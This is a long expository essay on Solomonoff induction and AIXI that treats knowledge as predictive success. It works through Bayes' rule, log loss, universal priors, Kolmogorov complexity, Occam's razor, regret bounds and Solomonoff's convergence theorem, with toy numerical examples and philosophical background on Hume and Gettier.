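# Solomonoff Induction and AIXI: Knowledge as the Ability to Predict Observations, and Its Limits

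## Predicting observations and the question of what it is to know

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Its predictor considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. In the late 1990s Marcus Hutter combined this predictor with decision theory to define AIXI, an ideal agent that uses its predictions to choose its actions. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) illustrates the difference between the two with astronomy and chess. Someone who predicts the movement of the planets has no effect on them, whereas a chess player's moves help determine what the player sees next. Both theories assume unlimited computing power, so nobody can build either system exactly.

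In 2022 Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Solomonoff induction and AIXI "operationalize knowledge as the ability to predict observations". On this account, the less a system's observations surprise it, the more it knows. Demski considered the idea inadequate as a theory of truth, but it is still the most exact proposal available because it expresses how much a system knows as a number.

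### Operationalising a concept

To operationalise a concept is to tie it to a procedure that measures it. The idea goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman, whose laboratory at Harvard reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before. Every existing gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones to measure them. In 1927 he concluded that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He applied this even to length. Measuring the distance to a goal post with a ruler and inferring the distance to a remote star are different operations, so strictly speaking they give two concepts. Bridgman allowed physicists to keep one word for both as long as the methods agree wherever their ranges overlap.

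Psychologists used the idea in a weaker form. Edward Tolman, who studied problem solving in rats, operationalised hunger as "time since last feeding". He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could control in an experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), which covers both men, reports that philosophers now mostly regard the strong version as extreme and outmoded, since a method of measurement covers only one part of what a word means. It also describes the philosopher Donald Gillies's objection that if the procedure is the definition, nobody can ask whether the procedure is any good. For example, a rat that ate an hour ago would by definition be less hungry than one that ate five hours ago, even if the first rat had a tapeworm.

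Demski's sentence can therefore be read in two ways. The modest reading, in the spirit of Tolman, is that predictive success is a useful but possibly misleading indicator of knowledge. The bold reading, in the spirit of Bridgman, is that knowledge is nothing more than predictive success, so it makes no sense to ask whether a perfect predictor might still be ignorant of something. The two readings are easy to confuse because the measurements are the same under both.

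One reason to measure prediction is that people can agree on how well a machine predicted its observations even if they disagree about what it was observing. Suppose a machine's only information about a room comes from a camera, which sends it a frame of black and white dots every second. The machine must estimate how likely each dot in the next frame is to be white. Two onlookers might disagree about whether the camera is pointed at solid objects, a swarm of atoms, or a recording, and still agree about which dots came out white, so they can agree on how well the machine predicted them. To test whether the machine knew what was in the room, they would also need a list of objects they both accept and a way to tell which part of the machine's workings stands for which object. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* introduces the theory with a similar question about what a robot will probably see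 next, given three years of data from its webcam.

### Bits, probabilities and Bayes' rule

A bit is a choice between two possibilities, written as 0 or 1. If 1 stands for heads, four heads in a row are the string 1111. A frame of 100 by 100 black and white dots is a string of 10,000 bits, and a day of frames is a much longer string. An observation is one symbol of such a string, either a bit or a whole frame.

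Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a rule that takes any finite string of past bits and returns a probability for each possible next bit. A rule that always returns one half is a predictor, though a bad one for data with regular patterns.

Better predictors learn, and the standard way to learn is Bayes' rule. It starts from a set of hypotheses, each of which describes how the observations arise and so gives a probability to every string. Before any data come in, each hypothesis h has a prior probability P(h). After data D, its probability becomes

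P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D),

where P(D | h) is the probability that h gave to the data, and P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all the hypotheses. In words, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how strongly it expected what happened.

Legg gives the example of a coin that has heads on both sides, tails on both sides, or one of each, where each hypothesis starts with probability 1/3. The coin then lands heads four times. The probability of this is 1 for the double-headed coin, 1/16 for the fair coin and 0 for the double-tailed coin, so Bayes' rule puts 16/17 on the double-headed coin and 1/17 on the fair one. The predicted probability of heads on the next flip is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by these probabilities: 16/17 × 1 + 1/17 × 1/2 = 33/34.

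### Scoring a prediction

The log loss of a prediction, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8. If the predictor was certain, the loss is zero when it was right and infinite when it was wrong. For Legg's coin, the losses are as follows:

| Heads so far | Weight on the double-headed coin | Probability of heads next | Cost if heads comes |
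| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.26 bits |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.15 bits |
| 3 | 8/9 | 17/18 | 0.08 bits |
| 4 | 16/17 | 33/34 | 0.04 bits |

The learner's total loss over the first four flips is about 1.5 bits, compared with 4 bits for someone who said "one half" every time. Learning shows up on this measure as a smaller loss on each successive flip. A tail on the fifth flip, however, would add a loss of about 5 bits, because the learner has become so confident of heads.

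The probabilities of the successive bits multiply to give the probability of the whole string, and logarithms turn products into sums. As Sterkenburg shows, the total log loss is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the entire string. For four heads that probability is 17/48, so the total is again about 1.5 bits. Scoring the machine in the room dot by dot gives the same total as scoring it frame by frame.

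### Programs, universal machines and shared information

Three hypotheses are enough for a coin, but a room requires far more, and Solomonoff used programs to get them. A program is a finite string of instructions, which is itself a string of bits. Legg's example is a single line of C that prints the digit 1 forever. A program can also compute probabilities. The hypothesis "the coin is fair" corresponds to a program that returns 1/2 regardless of what it has read so far.

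A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Mathematicians use the universal Turing machine, named after Alan Turing, but Legg points out that an ordinary computer would also be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of a sentence depends on the language.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, or equivalently the average reduction in log loss for an ideal predictor. Suppose a lamp in the room is on half the time. Without the camera, the best prediction is a probability of 1/2 that the lamp is on, which gives a log loss of 1 bit. If the frame is bright exactly when the lamp is on, seeing the frame reduces the loss to zero, so the mutual information between frame and lamp is 1 bit. If the brightness is wrong 11 per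 cent of the time, whichever state the lamp is in, the mutual information is about half a bit, and if the lens cap is on, it is zero.

### The problem of induction

All of these predictions go from what someone has observed to what nobody has observed yet, and in 1739 David Hume asked what justifies that step. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* presents Hume's example of bread. Bread of a certain appearance has always been nourishing, so people expect the next piece to be nourishing too. This inference seems to assume that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume argued that no reasoning can support this assumption. Pure logic cannot prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction, and any argument from past experience to the future is circular, because it already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that people expect the bread to nourish them because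 of custom, not reason.

Number puzzles raise the same difficulty. Most people continue 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9. Legg gives a formula, 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), that produces the same four numbers and then 33. Both rules fit the four numbers perfectly, so a preference for 9 has to come from something other than those numbers.

What Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view" descends from Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. It requires a rational person to hold degrees of belief that fit together and to revise them by Bayes' rule, but it does not specify which degrees of belief to start with. These starting beliefs, called the prior, express the person's assumptions about how the world behaves, and nothing justifies those assumptions absolutely. Induction is therefore sound relative to a prior, much as a deduction is valid relative to its premises.

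The assumptions matter in practice. Suppose the coin in Legg's example is bent and lands heads nine times in ten. Once the learner has seen one head and one tail, only the fair-coin hypothesis remains, and the learner predicts 1/2 from then on. Its log loss is 1 bit per flip, whereas a predictor that gave heads a probability of 0.9 would average about 0.47 bits. The learner applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior gave the bent coin no weight. Researchers in machine learning have a parallel doctrine called "no free lunch", which holds that the assumptions that make a learning method succeed in some circumstances make it fail in others.

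Not everyone accepts that Bayesianism answers Hume's challenge. The classic defence of the Bayesian answer is Howson's *Hume's Problem* (2000), which starts from two conflicting thoughts. Hume held that successful prediction, however often repeated, shows nothing about whether the predicting theory is true. Yet physicists predict some quantities to many decimal places, and it is hard to believe that they could do so with a theory that was simply false. De Canson's *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025) examines the claim that Bayes' rule answers Hume's challenge, and Sterkenburg cites her as a critic of both the Bayesian answer's historical pedigree and its success.

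Solomonoff's theory is relevant to this debate because its advocates claim to have a prior that suits every circumstance, which the establishment view rules out. Legg writes that the problem of induction might count as solved if one could compute the predictions.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

When philosophers ask what knowledge is, they are usually asking what it takes for a person to know that something is the case, such as that a shop is open, rather than how to score knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out a well-known analysis, on which a person knows a claim if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The third condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is sure for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if it does. The entry calls it "a bit of a convenient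 fiction" that this analysis was ever widely accepted; the people who spelled it out were mostly its twentieth-century attackers.

The most famous attack on the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief is Gettier's (1963) *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he hardly knows it, since his grounds concern the wrong man. Most philosophers agree that such cases refute the analysis as it stands. They have proposed many repairs, including Robert Nozick's requirement that a belief track the truth, but none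 has won general acceptance.

Even so, the three conditions show what a predictive measure leaves out. Take the claim that there is a vase on the table in the room with the camera. The claim is true only if the vase is there. The machine believes it only if some state of the machine counts as a belief about a vase, and that belief is justified only if the frames so far support it. Log loss involves none of these conditions. It is a total for the whole stream of frames, and anyone with a record of the frames and the machine's predictions can calculate it without finding out whether the room has a vase in it.

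## How Solomonoff induction turns past observations into predictions

Legg picked the three hypotheses that his coin learner compared, along with their starting weights. Solomonoff induction gets both from a computer that runs random programs. Suppose someone flips a fair coin repeatedly, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and feeds the bits into a universal machine as a program. Most of these programs do nothing useful, but some print 1s forever and a few print the digits of π. The universal prior probability of a string is the probability that the machine's output begins with that string. Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by comparing the probability of the observations so far with the probability of the same observations followed by that bit.

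### Random programs on a monotone machine

The machine must be a monotone machine, which Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) define in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* as one that reads its input in one direction, writes its output in one direction, and works on a separate tape where it can move back and forth. It can never erase its output, so further input can only lengthen it. That suits observations, which arrive one at a time and stay in the record.

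A universal monotone machine can simulate every other monotone machine. Its input starts with a code word that identifies the machine to simulate, and the simulated machine reads the rest. No code word is the beginning of another, so the universal machine can detect where the code word ends without a marker.

A program is minimal for a string if the machine has read exactly that program, and nothing beyond it, when it writes the last bit of the string. Suppose the three bits 010 make the machine print 1s forever. The inputs 0100 and 0101 have the same effect, because the machine never reads the fourth bit. Counting them as well would count the same coin flips twice, so only 010 enters the sum. The probability of a string x is then

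M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all the minimal programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. The chance that three coin flips come out as 010 is 1/8, and every further bit in a program halves its weight. Legg estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long as one that prints 1s forever. If the short one took 30 bits and the long one 300, their weights would differ by a factor of 2^270.

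Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, distinguish deterministic programs, whose output is fixed, from samplers, which keep reading input bits after their own code and use them as random numbers. The simplest sampler copies each input bit to the output, so it behaves like a fair coin. Suppose its code takes 5 bits. To print 1111 in this way, the machine must read the code and then 1111, so this is a minimal program of 9 bits, with a weight of 1/512. That is the weight of the code, 1/32, times the 1/16 chance that a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sampler that uses several input bits to decide each output bit can also imitate a bent coin, which Legg's three hypotheses could not do.

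### Predicting the next bit

After a string x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x with a 1 added. Programs whose output does not begin with x appear in neither sum. The others keep their relative weights, exactly as hypotheses do under Bayes' rule.

The real sums have infinitely many terms and nobody can compute them exactly, but a toy example with four hypotheses shows how they behave. In this example, the code for "always 1" takes 3 bits, "1 and 0 alternating" takes 4, "ten 1s, then 0s" takes 7, and a fair coin takes 5. The observations so far are 1111.

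| Hypothesis | Weight | Weight × probability of 1111 | Weight × probability of 11111 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 | 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 |
| 1 and 0 alternating | 1/16 | 1/16 × 0 = 0 | 1/16 × 0 = 0 |
| Ten 1s, then 0s | 1/128 | 1/128 × 1 = 1/128 | 1/128 × 1 = 1/128 |
| Fair coin | 1/32 | 1/32 × 1/16 = 1/512 | 1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1024 |
| Sum | | 69/512 | 137/1024 |

The probability that the next bit is 1 is 137/1024 divided by 69/512, which is 137/138, or about 0.993. The second bit ruled out the alternating hypothesis. Each bit has halved the fair coin's product, while the products of the other two remaining hypotheses have not changed.

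Now suppose that six more 1s arrive, so that the observations are ten 1s.

| Hypothesis | Weight × probability of ten 1s | Weight × probability of eleven 1s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 1 | 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 | 1/8 × 1 = 1/8 |
| 1 and 0 alternating | 1/16 × 0 = 0 | 1/16 × 0 = 0 |
| Ten 1s, then 0s | 1/128 × 1 = 1/128 | 1/128 × 0 = 0 |
| Fair coin | 1/32 × 1/1024 = 1/32768 | 1/32 × 1/2048 = 1/65536 |
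| Sum | 4353/32768 | 8193/65536 |

The probability of another 1 is now 8193/8706, or about 0.941, so the predictor is less sure of a 1 after ten of them than it was after four. "Always 1" and "ten 1s, then 0s" predict the same first ten bits, and "always 1" is still ahead by 16 to 1 only because its code is four bits shorter. They differ on the eleventh bit. If it is a 1, the predictor gives another 1 a probability of 16385/16386. If it is a 0, the log loss on that bit is about 4.1 bits, and the predictor then gives another 0 a probability of 1025/1026.

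### Why some probability goes missing

All four hypotheses in the toy case produce output forever, but many programs do not. Adding an 8-bit program that prints 1111 and stops, with weight 2/512, raises M(1111) from 69/512 to 71/512. The program contributes nothing to M(11111) or M(11110), because it never prints a fifth bit. The predicted probabilities are now 137/142 for a 1 and 1/142 for a 0, and the remaining 4/142, almost 3 per cent, is assigned to neither bit.

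An ordinary probability distribution, which mathematicians call a measure, gives each string exactly as much probability as its two one-bit continuations have together. A semimeasure ν meets a weaker condition:

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1),

with a probability of at most 1 for the empty string. M is a semimeasure because of the programs that stop, and also because of programs that go on computing forever without printing anything more. It would be tidier to leave such programs out, but no program can produce a list of exactly the computable measures, whereas listing all the monotone machines is easy.

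Some writers have read the missing probability as the chance that the observations come to an end, perhaps because the universe does. Sterkenburg is sceptical, asking why, if a string of bits can represent any prediction problem, it should not also represent the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures mainly as a technical necessity. Solomonoff described a way to rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one. In the toy case this means dividing by 138/142, which brings the probability of a 1 back to 137/138. The drawback, as Legg points out, is that a computer can approximate M from below but not the rescaled version.

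### Kolmogorov complexity

The shortest program that outputs a string contributes more to M than any other program, and its length is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, K. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a number made up of a thousand 9s with one made up of a thousand random digits. A short loop prints the 9s, but a program for the random digits has to contain all of them. The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" does not count as a description because it fits a great many numbers. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, and no program can compute K for every string.

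Rathmanner and Hutter treat M(x) as roughly 2^(−K(x)), as if the shortest program contributed nearly all of the sum. Sterkenburg notes that the two quantities do not quite match, even ignoring constant factors.

The drop in confidence after ten 1s also occurs in the full theory. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n 1s, the probability of a 0 is about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093, because "a million 1s, then 0s" has a shorter program, though both probabilities are tiny. They admit that this may seem absurd, but defend it by noting that simple numbers do appear more often than complicated ones of similar size, for instance on web pages. They add that someone who had lost count of the 1s would average over many values of n, which would smooth out the peaks in probability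 at simple numbers.

### The universal prior as a mixture

Solomonoff first reported his theory in 1960. His 1964 paper contained several proposals, including one that used random programs and another that took a weighted average over all computable probability distributions. According to Sterkenburg, the presentation was not fully rigorous, and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the exact framework in 1970 and 1971. Solomonoff also described something like Kolmogorov complexity before Kolmogorov did, which makes him one of the field's three independent founders, with Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

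The hypotheses in Levin's version of the average are all the lower-semicomputable semimeasures. A semimeasure is lower-semicomputable if some program can produce better and better lower bounds on each of its probabilities, even though nobody can ever tell how far a bound still is from the true value. These are the semimeasures that monotone machines generate from random input. The average, or mixture, is

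ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x),

where the sum runs over every semimeasure ν on a computable list. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that outputs ν's position on the list. Legg explains why the position itself would be a poor measure of complexity. Position 2^1000 is enormous but easy to describe, whereas a far smaller number whose 100 binary digits are random has no short description.

The mixture represents randomness differently from the sum over programs. The mixture treats a fair coin as one hypothesis, with a single weight, that gives 1111 a probability of 1/16, while the sum over programs treats it as a family of deterministic programs, one for each string the coin might produce. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the connection with two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that the cat is behind the first door has a probabilistic belief,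 although each possible arrangement is definite.

Mathematicians had long known that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that, apart from the value for the empty string, sums over random programs and mixtures with positive, lower-semicomputable weights define exactly the same class of priors. One half of the proof groups the universal machine's programs by their opening code words. Programs with the same code word make the universal machine imitate the same machine, so together they contribute that machine's semimeasure multiplied by the code word's weight. Adding up these contributions gives a mixture.

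The other half starts from a mixture and builds a universal machine to match it. If a hypothesis has weight 3/8, the construction splits this into 1/4 + 1/8 and gives the corresponding machine two code words, of 2 and 3 bits. Random input then selects that machine with probability 3/8. Repeating this for every hypothesis produces a universal machine with the required prior. Sterkenburg calls the result a representation theorem and extends it to random bits that don't come from a fair coin. The bits can follow almost any computable distribution, provided that no single infinite sequence has a positive probability, and the class of priors stays the same.

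Every prior in the class is dominant, meaning it gives each string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any one hypothesis gives it. In the toy case, that fraction is 1/32 for the fair coin, whatever the string. Wood and colleagues also show that a semimeasure can be dominant without being one of Solomonoff's priors. Each of Solomonoff's priors loses some probability at every string, because any program that prints the string and continues has a slightly longer counterpart that stops after printing it. They then construct a dominant semimeasure that gives 0 and 1 a probability of exactly one half each at the first step. Since it loses no probability there, it cannot be one of Solomonoff's priors.

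### Where the knowledge sits

If knowledge is the ability to predict observations, then what a Solomonoff predictor knows after 1111 is contained in its predictive distribution, the probabilities it gives to all possible continuations. A program affects those probabilities only through its length and output. Suppose that one of the programs behind the predictions for the room with the camera contains a detailed simulation of a vase on a table. The calculation doesn't depend on which part of the program represents the vase, or on whether any part does, so a program with the same length and output but nothing like a vase in it would get the same weight.

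The predictions do not determine the weights, so the predictor does not necessarily believe its most heavily weighted hypothesis. The mixture ξ is itself a lower-semicomputable semimeasure, so it is one of its own hypotheses. Suppose we halve every weight and then add one half to the weight of ξ. The new mixture is half of ξ plus another half of ξ, so it makes exactly the same predictions as before, but its most heavily weighted hypothesis is now ξ, with more than half of the total weight.

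Rathmanner and Hutter accept this consequence. They write that people find models satisfying, but that for making decisions "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance".

### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Solomonoff's theory makes this advice exact and justifies it. Suppose that the world runs on some program of at most 10 bits, and that every 10-bit string is equally likely. A 3-bit program ignores the last 7 bits, so 128 of the 1,024 strings amount to that program, and its probability is 1/8. A 7-bit program gets only 8 of the strings, so its probability is 1/128. The shorter program is therefore 16 times as likely, and they call this argument "a fundamental justification for Occam's razor". The theory also keeps every hypothesis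 consistent with the observations, a principle they trace to Epicurus.

In astronomy, for example, defenders of the Earth-centred system added circles upon circles to make it fit the observed positions of the planets. Adding complications like these can make any hypothesis match its data, but a program that merely stores the data must be about as long as the shortest description of the data, so its weight is small whenever the data are complex.

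Troiani and Murfet show that code length is not the only kind of simplicity that matters for statistical models with adjustable parameters. For example, a bent coin might have an unknown chance of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Describing this family of coins takes a fixed number of bits, however long the data. Not knowing which coin in the family is the right one adds more bits as the flips accumulate, but their bound on this addition grows only as half the logarithm of the number of flips, about 5 bits for 1,000 flips. For well-behaved models, the coefficient of the logarithm is half the number of parameters, so a model with more parameters has a weaker guarantee even if its code is equally short.

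Sterkenburg doubts that simplicity explains why the predictor works. The random bits need not come from a fair coin, so a program's length need not determine its weight. If each bit were 1 with probability 2/3, the program 111 would have a weight of 8/27 and the equally long program 000 a weight of 1/27, but the class of priors as a whole would be the same. The predictions provably converge on the right ones because of dominance, which does not depend on how anyone writes the prior down. Wood and colleagues, including Hutter, also say that the convergence proofs need only dominance, and they leave open whether the additional properties of Solomonoff's priors are useful.

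The toy case supports him. If two of the code lengths are swapped, so that "ten 1s, then 0s" takes 3 bits and "always 1" takes 7, then after ten 1s the predictor gives an eleventh 1 a probability of only about 0.06. If the eleventh bit is 1, the log loss is about 4.1 bits, "ten 1s, then 0s" is ruled out, and the predictor gives a twelfth 1 a probability of 1025/1026. The predictor recovers from a wrong guess under either assignment of lengths, with the same log loss.

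Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if nearly all of them are tiny, so every prior of this kind must give most hypotheses very little weight. This doesn't justify Occam's razor, because it holds for any ordering of the hypotheses, including those that put "ten 1s, then 0s" before "always 1". To favour "always 1", the padding argument assumes that this hypothesis has the shorter program, which depends on the machine, and that all long strings are equally likely to be the program of the world. Neither assumption follows from dominance, so the theory makes Occam's razor precise but doesn't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

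## What a universal predictor is guaranteed to learn

After ten 1s, the predictor with four hypotheses had most of its weight on "always 1". If the source is "ten 1s, then 0s", the predictor incurs about 4.1 bits of log loss on the eleventh bit. That is a lot for one bit, but the total loss over all time has a limit that anyone who knows the initial weights can calculate before the first observation.

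### The regret bound

A predictor's regret relative to another predictor is its own total log loss minus the other's. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that a mixture's regret relative to any of its hypotheses has a fixed upper bound. Let ξ be the mixture, h a hypothesis in it, and w the weight of h.

1. The probability ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × h(x). So ξ(x) ≥ w × h(x) for every string x, which is dominance.
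2. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides gives −log ξ(x) ≤ −log h(x) + log(1/w).
3. These logarithms are the two total log losses, so the mixture loses at most log(1/w) bits more than h.

A hypothesis whose program is L bits long has weight 2^(−L), so the limit for that hypothesis is L bits. This holds for every string of every length, wherever the string came from. Even if none of the hypotheses is right, the mixture does nearly as well as the best of them.

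If "ten 1s, then 0s" is true, it never gives a wrong prediction. Its program is 7 bits long, so the mixture can lose at most 7 bits in total. The toy weights add up to only 29/128, and multiplying them all by 128/29 makes them sum to 1 without changing any prediction. This raises the hypothesis's weight to 1/29, which lowers the limit to about 4.86 bits.

| Observations | Weight of "ten 1s, then 0s" | Log loss so far | Most that can still be lost |
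| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/29 | 0.00 bits | 4.86 bits |
| One 1 | 1/27 | 0.10 bits | 4.75 bits |
| Two 1s | 1/18 | 0.69 bits | 4.17 bits |
| Four 1s | 4/69 | 0.75 bits | 4.11 bits |
| Ten 1s | 256/4353 | 0.77 bits | 4.09 bits |
| Ten 1s and a 0 | 512/513 | 4.86 bits | 0.003 bits |

The last column applies the bound again at each stage, using the current weight instead of the starting weight. Apart from rounding, the last two columns always add up to 4.86. The loss is 0.58 bits on the second bit because that bit rules out the alternating hypothesis, and 4.1 bits on the eleventh because it rules out "always 1".

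The bound also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose someone always bets on the bit with the higher predicted probability. Whenever a bet loses, the actual bit had a predicted probability of at most one half, so the log loss was at least 1 bit. If a 7-bit program predicts every bit correctly, at most seven bets can lose, and in the toy case one does.

Sterkenburg points out that the mixture's predictions don't always converge on the correct bits of a sequence, even when some hypothesis's predictions do. The regret bound guarantees only that the mixture's running total of loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most a constant, so the two can still disagree about particular bits.

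### Knowledge measured in bits

These sums make precise the idea that knowledge is the ability to predict observations. The complexity of the source is the most there was to learn about it, and regret measures how much of that the predictor has already learned. Each bit of regret relative to a hypothesis doubles that hypothesis's weight. A predictor given the 7-bit program in advance would have had no loss. The mixture had to learn from the observations, so it made wrong or uncertain predictions along the way.

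Regret is a better measure of ignorance than log loss alone. Even a predictor that knows a coin is fair has an average log loss of 1 bit per flip. On a stream of 1s, the loss per symbol soon falls to almost zero. By total log loss, the coin's observer would seem to become more ignorant with every flip, even though there is nothing left to learn. Regret removes this unavoidable loss by subtracting the loss of the true distribution, but nobody can calculate regret without knowing that distribution.

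The amount to learn is finite only if some program computes the source's probabilities. For example, a bent coin's chance of heads could be a number that no program can calculate. The bound that Troiani and Murfet give for the loss from not knowing this number keeps growing, from about 5 bits at 1,000 flips to about 10 at a million. The total loss grows without limit, even though the loss per flip goes to zero.

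Complexity is also only an upper limit on how much the predictor can learn from the observations. Suppose that a 6-bit program makes exactly the same predictions as the 7-bit program that produces the data. The 6-bit program starts with twice the weight of the true one because it is one bit shorter, and the ratio stays the same because each observed bit multiplies both weights by the same factor. The true program's weight can therefore never exceed 1/3, however good the predictions become, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the predictor will find the true program.

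### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

The regret bound says how much a predictor can lose, but not how close its probabilities come to the right ones. For that, suppose that the observations come from a computable distribution μ. At each step, let p be the probability that μ gives to a 1 after the observations so far, and q the probability that the mixture gives to it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that

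Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where the sum runs over all time steps, E is the average over the sequences that μ might produce, and w is the weight of μ in the mixture. If w is 2^(−K(μ)), the right-hand side is about 0.35 × K(μ). An infinite sum of squared errors can stay finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so q converges to p with probability 1.

The proof uses relative entropy, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the true probability is p:

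d = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Natural logarithms give this loss in units of about 1.44 bits. The argument then has three steps.

1. By the chain rule, the average values of d at successive steps add up to the average of ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) for the whole string x. The reason is that the probabilities of successive bits multiply to give the probability of the string.
2. By dominance, μ(x)/ξ(x) is at most 1/w for every string, so the total is at most ln(1/w).
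3. Pinsker's inequality states that 2(p − q)² ≤ d. The squared errors therefore add up to at most half of ln(1/w).

If the mixture is a semimeasure, some probability goes missing at each step. This only increases the loss, so the third step still works.

Published versions of the theorem differ by a factor of two. Hutter's *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* has ln(1/w) on the right-hand side, while Hutter and Muchnik's *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (2007) quotes Solomonoff's bound with ½ ln(1/w). The two bounds agree because the first paper adds the squared errors for every possible symbol. With two symbols, the probabilities sum to one, so the errors on 0 and 1 are equally large and the sum is twice Solomonoff's, which counts only one of them.

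Suppose a 100-bit program describes a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The predictor's squared errors then add up to at most 34.7 on average. Each error of more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,470, however many times the coin is tossed.

A bound on the average total error still allows rare, much larger totals, but Hutter and Muchnik show that these are very unlikely. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that these errors add up to more than ln(1/w) + c is at most e^(−c/2). For the 100-bit coin, ln(1/w) is about 69, and the chance that the total exceeds that by more than 20 is less than 1 in 22,000.

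Hutter also derives a guarantee for decisions that do not affect the observations. Suppose the decision is to guess each flip of the coin, and the loss is the number of wrong guesses. Someone who knows the coin always guesses heads and is wrong about 1,000 times in 10,000 flips. By Hutter's bound, someone who guesses with the mixture makes at most about 600 more errors on average, or 60 per cent more. Over a million flips, someone who knows the coin makes about 100,000 errors, and the bound allows about 5,300 more, or about 5 per cent.

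The theorem is about differences between probabilities, and a difference can be tiny while the ratio is huge. The ratio matters to anyone insuring against a rare event. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, the true chance of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³), and the sequence has a 45 per cent chance of consisting entirely of 0s. If it does, the universal predictor's probability for a 1 is roughly 2^(−K(n)), which falls no faster than about 1/n². Both probabilities go to zero, but the predictor overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

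### Random sequences on which the predictions never settle

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. A fair coin could in principle land heads forever, and the universal predictor would then assign heads a probability approaching 1 instead of one half. This is hardly a defect, since the sequence looks nothing like the flips of a fair coin. A more natural question is whether the predictions converge on every sequence that does look random.

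Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of such sequences. In Leonid Levin's equivalent version, a sequence is random for μ if there is a constant c such that M(x) ≤ c × μ(x) for every string x that begins the sequence. This means that the universal predictor's total log loss is never more than a fixed number of bits lower than that of the true distribution μ. A sequence that is random in this sense passes every computable test of randomness, such as having the right long-run proportion of heads.

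A textbook contained a proof that the universal predictor converges on all these sequences. Hutter (2003) asked whether the result was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*. Hutter and Muchnik later reported that the proof was wrong and constructed a counterexample.

Their construction puts all infinite sequences in dictionary order, with 0 before 1. It then picks α, roughly the first sequence in this order that is random for a fair coin. No program can print α, but a program can approach it through earlier sequences, so the construction can include a hypothesis that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences before α. Wherever the next bit of α is 0, a 1 there would give a sequence that comes after α, so the hypothesis gives that 1 no probability and predicts 0 with certainty.

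Mixing eight parts of this hypothesis with one part of any universal predictor gives another universal predictor, because the mixture still dominates every hypothesis. But wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of all positions, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3. The correct probability for a fair coin is 1/2, so the error at these positions never shrinks to zero.

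This barely affects the predictor's score. Because the predictor dominates the fair coin and α is random, its total log loss on α stays within a fixed number of bits of the coin's. It keeps doing better than the coin on some bits and worse on others, and the differences roughly cancel. Two predictors can therefore be equal in knowledge, measured by total log loss up to a constant, and still disagree infinitely often about the next bit.

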